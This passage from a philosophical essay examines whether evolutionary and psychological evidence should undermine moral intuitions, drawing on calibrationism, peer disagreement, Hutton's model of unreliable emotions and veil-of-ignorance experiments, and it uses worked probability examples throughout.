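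The regress also requires doubt to spread from the discredited judgments to those the debunker relies on, and it may not. The loop case involves killing, but the debunker could use judgments about keeping promises to show that order of presentation is irrelevant. The debunker could also use verdicts on pushing the man, which hardly change with order.

Even if the doubt spreads, it need not cancel itself out. Suppose that a new argument adds ten points to our justification for believing that order is irrelevant, and that this takes eight points from our justification for trusting verdicts on the loop case. If half of that loss spreads to the moral judgments that support the claim about order, they lose four points. If half of their loss then passes back to the claim about order, the claim loses two of its ten new points and keeps eight. We still have less justification for trusting the loop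 verdicts than we did before. These figures are invented, but in Yeo's model the doubt would cancel out completely only if every step passed on the whole change.

Yeo concedes that we only ever check some moral judgments against others. An optometrist similarly uses her own eyes to test her patients' eyes, but she is still worth visiting unless there is some reason to think her eyesight is worse than theirs. Likewise, a selective debunking argument can succeed if we have better grounds for the judgments it relies on than for those it challenges.

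A sceptic might welcome the regress and argue that if we can check moral judgments only against other moral judgments, perhaps none of them is justified. This is a different argument, which does not depend on psychological findings. It would make ordinary beliefs about trees and tables unjustified too, because we can check eyesight only by using the senses. A sceptic who relies on a claim that something is morally irrelevant also uses a moral premise to show that no moral premise is justified, which May regards as self-defeating.

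A sceptic could legitimately get round May's objection by assuming for the sake of argument that our moral beliefs are justified, then trying to show that they discredit themselves. In the same way, if a thermometer reads 10 degrees and then 40 in the same bath, we can tell that it is faulty without having to trust it. But on the whole, our moral beliefs don't discredit themselves. If we take them at face value, selection appears to have given us many good values, such as fairness and care for children, along with some bad ones, such as hostility to outsiders, and that is a reason to correct the bad ones.

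Joyce and Street avoid this difficulty because their main premises concern what explains our beliefs and what would count as a coincidence, which are not moral matters. But sceptics who use these premises still rely on a standard for belief, that we ought to give up a belief if it could be true only by luck. Street suspects that her dilemma also applies to realism about reasons for belief. If it does, sceptics who think this standard holds independently of our attitudes undermine their own case. They could say that reasons for belief depend on our attitudes, but they would then have to explain why moral reasons can't depend on them too.

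### Whether reflection can correct a bad start

People question their moral feelings, argue, notice inconsistencies and change their minds, and over the centuries this has altered moral opinion a great deal. William FitzPatrick thinks that realists can use this fact to answer the evolutionary sceptic. Evolution gave us the ability to think, he says, but it does not dictate our conclusions, any more than it dictates the results of mathematics. On his account, we condemn the Taliban's treatment of girls because we see that it is cruel and unjust and deprives them of important opportunities. We believe it is wrong because it is wrong and we have understood why. FitzPatrick therefore rejects the assumption, which Baras attributes to most robust realists, that moral facts play no part in explaining moral beliefs.

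Street had considered a simpler form of this defence in 2006, on which reflection can correct for distortions in our values. She denies that it can, because we assess each value by means of other values, and those have the same history. If all our values were contaminated at the start, the ones we use to correct the others are contaminated too.

McKay (2023) develops the point against FitzPatrick in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?* He argues that reasoning about whether an act is wrong requires some prior notion of what makes acts wrong, and that it is hard to see where this notion would come from if not from evolved intuitions. FitzPatrick also appeals to suitably trained emotional experience. McKay replies that our emotions are as much a product of evolution as anything else about us, and that we would need moral knowledge to tell good training from bad. He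 imagines a scientist who learns that his data are inaccurate, and whose assistant tells him that careful reflection will still lead him to the right conclusions. Reflection will not do this unless the scientist has other data for comparison.

Realists might look for moral beliefs that selection did not influence. Russ Shafer-Landau suggests finding them by asking which beliefs would have brought our ancestors no advantage. The belief that all people have equal moral value seems a good candidate, and it would also help utilitarians defend equal concern for strangers. McKay objects that a belief's independence from selection does not make it more likely to be true. We trust our eyes and our grasp of simple arithmetic partly because animals that got such things wrong tended to die. Without some process that eliminates errors, a way of forming beliefs would be accurate only by accident.

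Culture might be such a process, but McKay doubts it. Ideas also compete, and they can spread for reasons unrelated to their truth. The belief that contraception is immoral leads people to have more children, who may then learn it from their parents. A belief in a duty to conquer one's neighbours can spread by conquest. Even the belief that everyone should have access to education may have spread because it makes societies richer.

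Terence Cuneo and Shafer-Landau suggest that some moral truths follow from the meanings of moral concepts. Anyone who understands cruelty and wrongness can see that cruelty is wrong, just as anyone who knows what a mermaid is can see that mermaids have tails. McKay points out that knowing mermaids have tails does not tell us whether there are any mermaids. If "cruelty" already implies wrongness, the sceptic will ask whether any act is really cruel in that sense. If it means only something like causing pain for pleasure, its wrongness no longer obviously follows from the meaning of the word.

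FitzPatrick objects that this kind of criticism assumes that our moral beliefs are bad to begin with. McKay replies that he assumes only that the intuitions we start from are *probably* misleading. He is right that reflection could not correct them if they were. But the scientist in his story has been told that the data are inaccurate, presumably by someone who compared them with something else. Nobody has made such a comparison for moral intuitions. McKay infers that they are probably misleading from the claim that selection was blind to moral truth, so his case against reflection can be no stronger than the arguments for that claim.

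## How much confidence the evidence should remove

A person who rejects moral scepticism may still be too confident in her moral judgments. Her confidence that an act is wrong could fall from 95 per cent to 85 or 60 per cent, and she could still believe that it is wrong. Moral humility is a matter of degree, so someone who accepts that the experiments should lower her confidence still has to work out by how much.

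### Evidence about one's own reliability

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well a person judges. When a doctor is deciding whether a child has measles, the rash is first-order evidence. If she learns that she gets such diagnoses right only 70 per cent of the time, that is higher-order evidence. According to calibrationism, her confidence should match the reliability she ought to expect of herself, so she should be about 70 per cent sure, however clear the rash looks.

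Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, concludes that when evidence casts doubt on a way of forming beliefs, we have to set aside the beliefs it produces while we decide how far to trust it. Philosophers call this the independence requirement. Koon gives the example of Alex, whose colleague tells him that she has put a drug in his coffee which makes half the people who take it hallucinate geese. On his way home he sees three geese in a field. He reasons that he is seeing geese, that he would only be imagining them if he were hallucinating, and so that the drug hasn't affected him. Even if the geese are real, this argument is hopeless, because it relies on the experience he has been given reason to doubt.

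Koon uses the requirement to rebuild the evolutionary argument for scepticism. On this account, natural selection gave people moral intuitions because these helped them cooperate, and things selected or designed for one job are usually useless for others. In another example, a physicist tells Pete that a clicking black box detects "morphic resonance fields", but Pete then learns that it is a defective metronome. He should stop trusting it as a detector, even though he has no idea what morphic resonance fields are. Someone might reply that morality is largely about cooperation, so intuitions that evolved for cooperation could also be good at detecting moral truths. Koon answers that our only grounds for believing this are our moral intuitions, which we have had to set aside. Like Street, Koon directs the argument only at moral realism, and hopes that people who accept the argument will give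 up realism and keep their claim to moral knowledge.

Koon calls the independence requirement the least secure part of the argument. The main objection is that it may force people to ignore good reasons. Suppose that Ann and Ben have each stayed up all night to prove the same theorem, and both know that people this tired make a subtle mistake in half their proofs. If they set their proofs aside, as the requirement demands, each should be 50 per cent confident, even though Ann's proof is sound and Ben's is not. Thomas Kelly's total-evidence view allows Ann to count her proof as well as her tiredness, so she may be entitled to more confidence than Ben. A calibrationist will reply that Ben's proof looks just as good to him as Ann's does to her.

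The objection is more persuasive when a person can set out her reasons for others to check. If a colleague who has slept well goes through Ann's proof, Ann no longer has to rely on her own tired judgment. Someone who just feels that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong has much less to weigh against evidence that such feelings are unreliable. Koon points out that even on Kelly's view, such evidence will often defeat a belief.

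### From reliability to confidence

Some invented figures show how calibrationism works. Suppose a woman considers 100 acts, of which 50 are wrong, and her intuitions are right 90 per cent of the time about both the wrong acts and the innocent ones. She will condemn 45 of the wrong acts and 5 of the innocent ones. Since 45 of the 50 acts she condemns are wrong, if she starts with no idea whether an act is wrong and then feels that it is, she should be 90 per cent confident that it is. If her intuitions are right only 80 per cent of the time, she should be 80 per cent confident.

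Suppose a friend, who is also right 80 per cent of the time, agrees with her. If their mistakes are independent, they will both be right about 64 per cent of acts and both be wrong about 4 per cent. So when they agree, they are right 64 times out of 68, or about 94 per cent of the time. But people who grew up together may make the same mistakes. If the friend shares her verdict half the time, right or wrong, and judges independently the other half, they will both be right about 72 per cent of acts and both be wrong about 12 per cent. Their agreement then supports only about 86 per cent confidence.

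| What she has to go on | Confidence it supports |
|---|---|
| One intuition, right 90% of the time | 90% |
| One intuition, right 80% of the time | 80% |
| Two that agree, each right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes | 94% |
| Two that agree, each right 80% of the time, with a shared source half the time | 86% |
| One intuition, right 50% of the time | 50% |

Moral intuitions that are right half the time are no better than a coin toss and give a person no support for her judgments. Intuitions that are right more often give her some support, but even a modest loss of reliability can matter. If she learns that her intuitions are right 80 per cent of the time rather than 90, her chance of being wrong doubles, although she can keep most of her confidence.

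### Why nobody knows the real figures

Nobody knows how reliable people's moral intuitions are, because there is no independent way to check them. Cullity, in *As You Were?*, compares them with first impressions of people. If Betty seems friendly when you meet her, you will eventually find out whether she is, and after you have met enough people you will have some idea how good your first impressions are. When a plan seems shabby, you can look for what makes it shabby, but deciding that it is exploitative or disloyal takes another moral judgment.

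Experiments can sometimes set an upper limit on how reliable a set of moral judgments is. Lanteri's participants split so evenly over the footbridge case that at most 53 per cent of their verdicts could be right. But this limit applies to one group's answers to one question. To estimate how reliable one woman's objection to pushing the man is, we would also have to decide which of her other judgments to compare it with. Her objection is a judgment about killing, about strangers and about a bizarre emergency, and she may be much better at judging some of these than others.

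So we can't use calibrationism to work out that we should be, say, 73 per cent confident that the push is wrong. It is more useful for comparing judgments, since we can often tell which of two is likely to be less reliable without knowing how often either is wrong.

### Which judgments should lose most

We should lose the most confidence in our verdicts on strange and disputed cases. People have little experience of such cases, often can't explain their answers, and are more likely to change them when the wording or order changes. Kumar and May accept that the evidence on framing might make us slightly less confident in all our moral beliefs, but they think it has a large effect only on "unconfident assessments about tricky dilemmas". If someone is only 60 per cent sure that it is right to turn the trolley, even a small loss of confidence could leave her with no opinion.

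The belief that gratuitous cruelty is wrong is much less vulnerable to such doubts. Almost everyone shares it, and consequentialists and deontologists can both defend it, for different reasons. Someone who already had good grounds to be 95 per cent sure of it would be about 99 per cent sure after adding an independent intuition that is right only 80 per cent of the time. Doubts about that one intuition should therefore lower her confidence only slightly.

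Agreement about cruelty might still be weaker evidence than it seems. If evolution gave everybody the same aversion, a million people who share it may provide little more evidence than one. Koon also argues that we can't dismiss the evolutionary argument by saying that torturing children is obviously wrong, since the geese might seem just as obvious to Alex. But Alex knows how likely the drug is to cause hallucinations, whereas Koon's reason for doubting moral intuitions is a broad generalisation about what evolved abilities can do. Many people will be less sure of that generalisation than that torturing children is wrong. Under the independence requirement, they can't use this comparison. If they reject the requirement, as Kelly does, they can keep nearly all their confidence.

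### What disagreement adds

The independence requirement comes from debates about what to do when equally capable people disagree. Suppose two doctors with the same information are each right 80 per cent of the time about whether it is wrong to override a patient's wishes, and they reach opposite verdicts about a patient. Neither is more likely than the other to be right, so each should be 50 per cent confident in their own verdict. Neither can argue that the other is less reliable because they got this case wrong, since the two disagree about who got it wrong.

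A single disagreement can therefore lower confidence as much as learning that one's intuition is no better than a coin toss. In the footbridge case, disagreement could replace much of the psychological evidence as a reason for doubt. Somebody who knows that thoughtful people disagree about pushing the man has a reason to doubt her own verdict, even if she has never heard of personal force.

Psychology can help someone decide how much weight to give philosophers' disagreement about whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, more than twice as many philosophers opposed the push as favoured it. If all of them had judged independently and were even slightly better than chance, a majority that large would be very strong evidence that the push is wrong. But they have read the same articles, and many probably feel the same aversion to the push. Evidence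 about where that aversion comes from could show that the majority counts for less than its size suggests. Psychology can also reveal a mistake that everybody makes, which a survey of opinions can't do.

Someone weighing this evidence could count the same mistake twice. If half of a group reads the push case before the switch case and half reads it after, the order will cause some of their disagreement. A person who has already lowered her confidence because of the disagreement shouldn't, on learning about the order effect, lower it again by as much as that effect would justify on its own.

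### Noticing when a feeling is unreliable

People may be able to improve their moral judgments as well as lower their confidence in them. Hutton, in *Unreliable Emotions and Ethical Knowledge*, argues that a person with unreliable emotions can still form reliable moral beliefs if she notices when something is wrong with an emotion and sets it aside. In his analogy, Amina and Saira have the same eyesight, which is accurate 99 per cent of the time by day but only 50 per cent at night. Amina always believes her eyes, and if she looks at things equally often by day and night, 74.5 per cent of her beliefs are true. Saira makes no judgments after dark, so 99 per cent of her beliefs are true.

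Hutton then imagines that Amina has 1,000 moral emotions, such as guilt or indignation, of which 800 fit the situation and 200 do not. She has misgivings about 200 of the 1,000, meaning that she feels bad about having them, as when she is embarrassed to find herself indignant at a harmless remark. Of these misgivings, 160 are about emotions that don't fit and 40 are about emotions that do. If she forms no belief when she has a misgiving, she has 760 true beliefs and 40 false ones, so she is right 95 per cent of the time. If she also forms no belief when she feels doubt, which happens with another 32 of the emotions that don't fit and 8 of those that do, she is right 98.9 per cent of the time.

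A person can also look for other signs that her emotional reaction is misleading. She may be irritable because of something irrelevant, such as a neighbour's lawnmower, or her reaction may conflict with what she believes about similar cases. Other people's reactions can also help. Hutton calculates that if a person and her friend each have an independent 95 per cent chance of noticing a warning sign when an emotion is misleading, there is a 99.75 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

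This works only if the misgivings are mostly about misleading emotions. If Amina's 200 misgivings had been spread at random, they would have removed 160 good emotions and 40 misleading ones, and she would still be right only 80 per cent of the time. A man who grew up in a homophobic town may feel indignant when he sees two men kiss and not be embarrassed by his indignation, and his neighbours won't correct him. Hutton accepts that his method can't help people whose emotions are this badly distorted. Order effects may also be hard to catch, since people seem to have no feeling that warns them, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that asking philosophers to reflect did not reduce these effects.

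Cullity recommends treating a moral intuition as evidence but looking for support when the matter is important or controversial. Someone who feels a plan is shabby should try to say what is wrong with it. If she can't, she should be more doubtful, but she need not give up her verdict, because people can respond to reasons they can't put into words. Cullity thinks it would be self-defeating to distrust all our judgments about reasons, since we can't show that any judgment is unreliable without telling good reasons from bad ones.

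People are so good at finding respectable reasons for their moral judgments that finding one should not reassure them much. Someone who decides that another person's plan is wrong because it exploits a friend could test that reason by asking whether she would object to a plan of her own that exploited somebody in the same way.

### Imagining oneself in everyone's place

Another method comes from Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, turned this into an exercise. Before judging the footbridge case, participants imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people involved, and said what they would want for themselves. The push would give them a five in six chance of surviving,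 against one in six if nobody acted. These participants were more likely to approve of the push in the ordinary version of the case than people who had not done the exercise.

The exercise had similar effects on a medical dilemma, a policy for self-driving cars and a real decision about which charity to support. Huang and her colleagues also checked whether thinking about probabilities alone could explain the results. In the car dilemma, which involved one passenger and nine pedestrians, some participants imagined a nine in ten chance of being the passenger. These participants were less willing to sacrifice the passenger than people who imagined an equal chance of being each person.

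Veil-of-ignorance reasoning looks most useful where self-interest distorts people's judgments. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked about a hospital with one ventilator left and two patients, a 65-year-old who had arrived first and a 25-year-old. Older participants tended to oppose giving the ventilator to the younger patient. After imagining that they had an equal chance of being either patient, they tended to support it. The researchers found this in a study of 414 people and again in one of 1,276.

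Almost everybody agrees that the age of the person judging shouldn't decide who gets a ventilator, so it is reasonable to call this a correction. It is less clear that the exercise corrects anything in the footbridge case, because the participants were not on the bridge or the track and had no interest of their own to set aside. They were asked to consider what a self-interested person would want, and someone who thinks the man has a right not to be pushed may object that this leaves out his right. Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialism, though Rawls used the veil of ignorance to argue against utilitarianism.

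### How people respond to explanations of their beliefs

Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo ran five experiments on how Americans recruited online respond to scientific explanations of beliefs, reported in *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*. In the first, 173 people read about Michael, who learns that a certain area of his brain was active when he expressed a belief. They then rated how his confidence should change, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 1.36 if the area was associated with true beliefs and −0.40 if it was associated with false ones. When Michael learned only that the area was associated with beliefs on that subject, the average was 0.83, although this gave him no reason to be more confident.

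Participants did not think that Michael should lose confidence in a *moral* belief, even when the brain area was associated with false beliefs. The moral beliefs were that it is wrong to kill an innocent person and wrong to kill animals for food. Perhaps participants thought that Michael had other good reasons for these beliefs, as Kelly's view would allow, or were just unwilling to give up moral beliefs. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and only some of the participants read about a moral belief.

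In later experiments, participants treated normal brain function as a sign that a belief is true. In one, 196 people read that Michael's belief in God was associated with a pattern of brain activity. They thought he should become more confident if the activity came from a brain system "doing what it evolved to do", and less confident if it came from a defect. Whether the activity was common or rare made no difference. Koon concludes nearly the opposite about morality, that intuitions doing what they evolved to do are unlikely to be reliable unless they evolved to detect the truth. But Plunkett and colleagues did not test evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs, so we can't assume people would respond to those the same way.

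The last experiment suggests that people apply debunking explanations selectively. In it, 539 people said how far they would trust a finding that linked either atheism or belief in God to normal or abnormal brain activity. The questions included whether the finding was probably true and whether other scientists should repeat it first. When the activity was abnormal rather than normal, atheists were more suspicious of the finding about atheism but less suspicious of the finding about belief in God. Believers showed no significant difference.

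Something similar could easily happen with research on moral judgment. A utilitarian may enjoy reading that people reject the push because it involves muscular force, and then look for flaws in a study that links approval of the push to low empathy. She could guard against this by asking whether she would accept the same methods and sample size if the result had gone against her. She should also be careful about deferring to an opponent just because he sounds surer than she does, since he may have ignored the evidence that made her less confident.

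Humility could also stop people from acting. Hutton's Amina forms no belief about 240 of her 1,000 emotions, which is sensible if she has time to think again. A passer-by at the switch doesn't have time, and doing nothing is also a choice that could be wrong. If he thinks it 60 per cent likely that he should turn the trolley, and a mistake would be equally bad either way, he should turn it. When one mistake would be much worse or harder to undo than the other, low confidence is a reason to choose the safer option. A judge who is only 80 per cent sure that a murderer deserves to die can send him to prison instead, which leaves time for another court to change the sentence.
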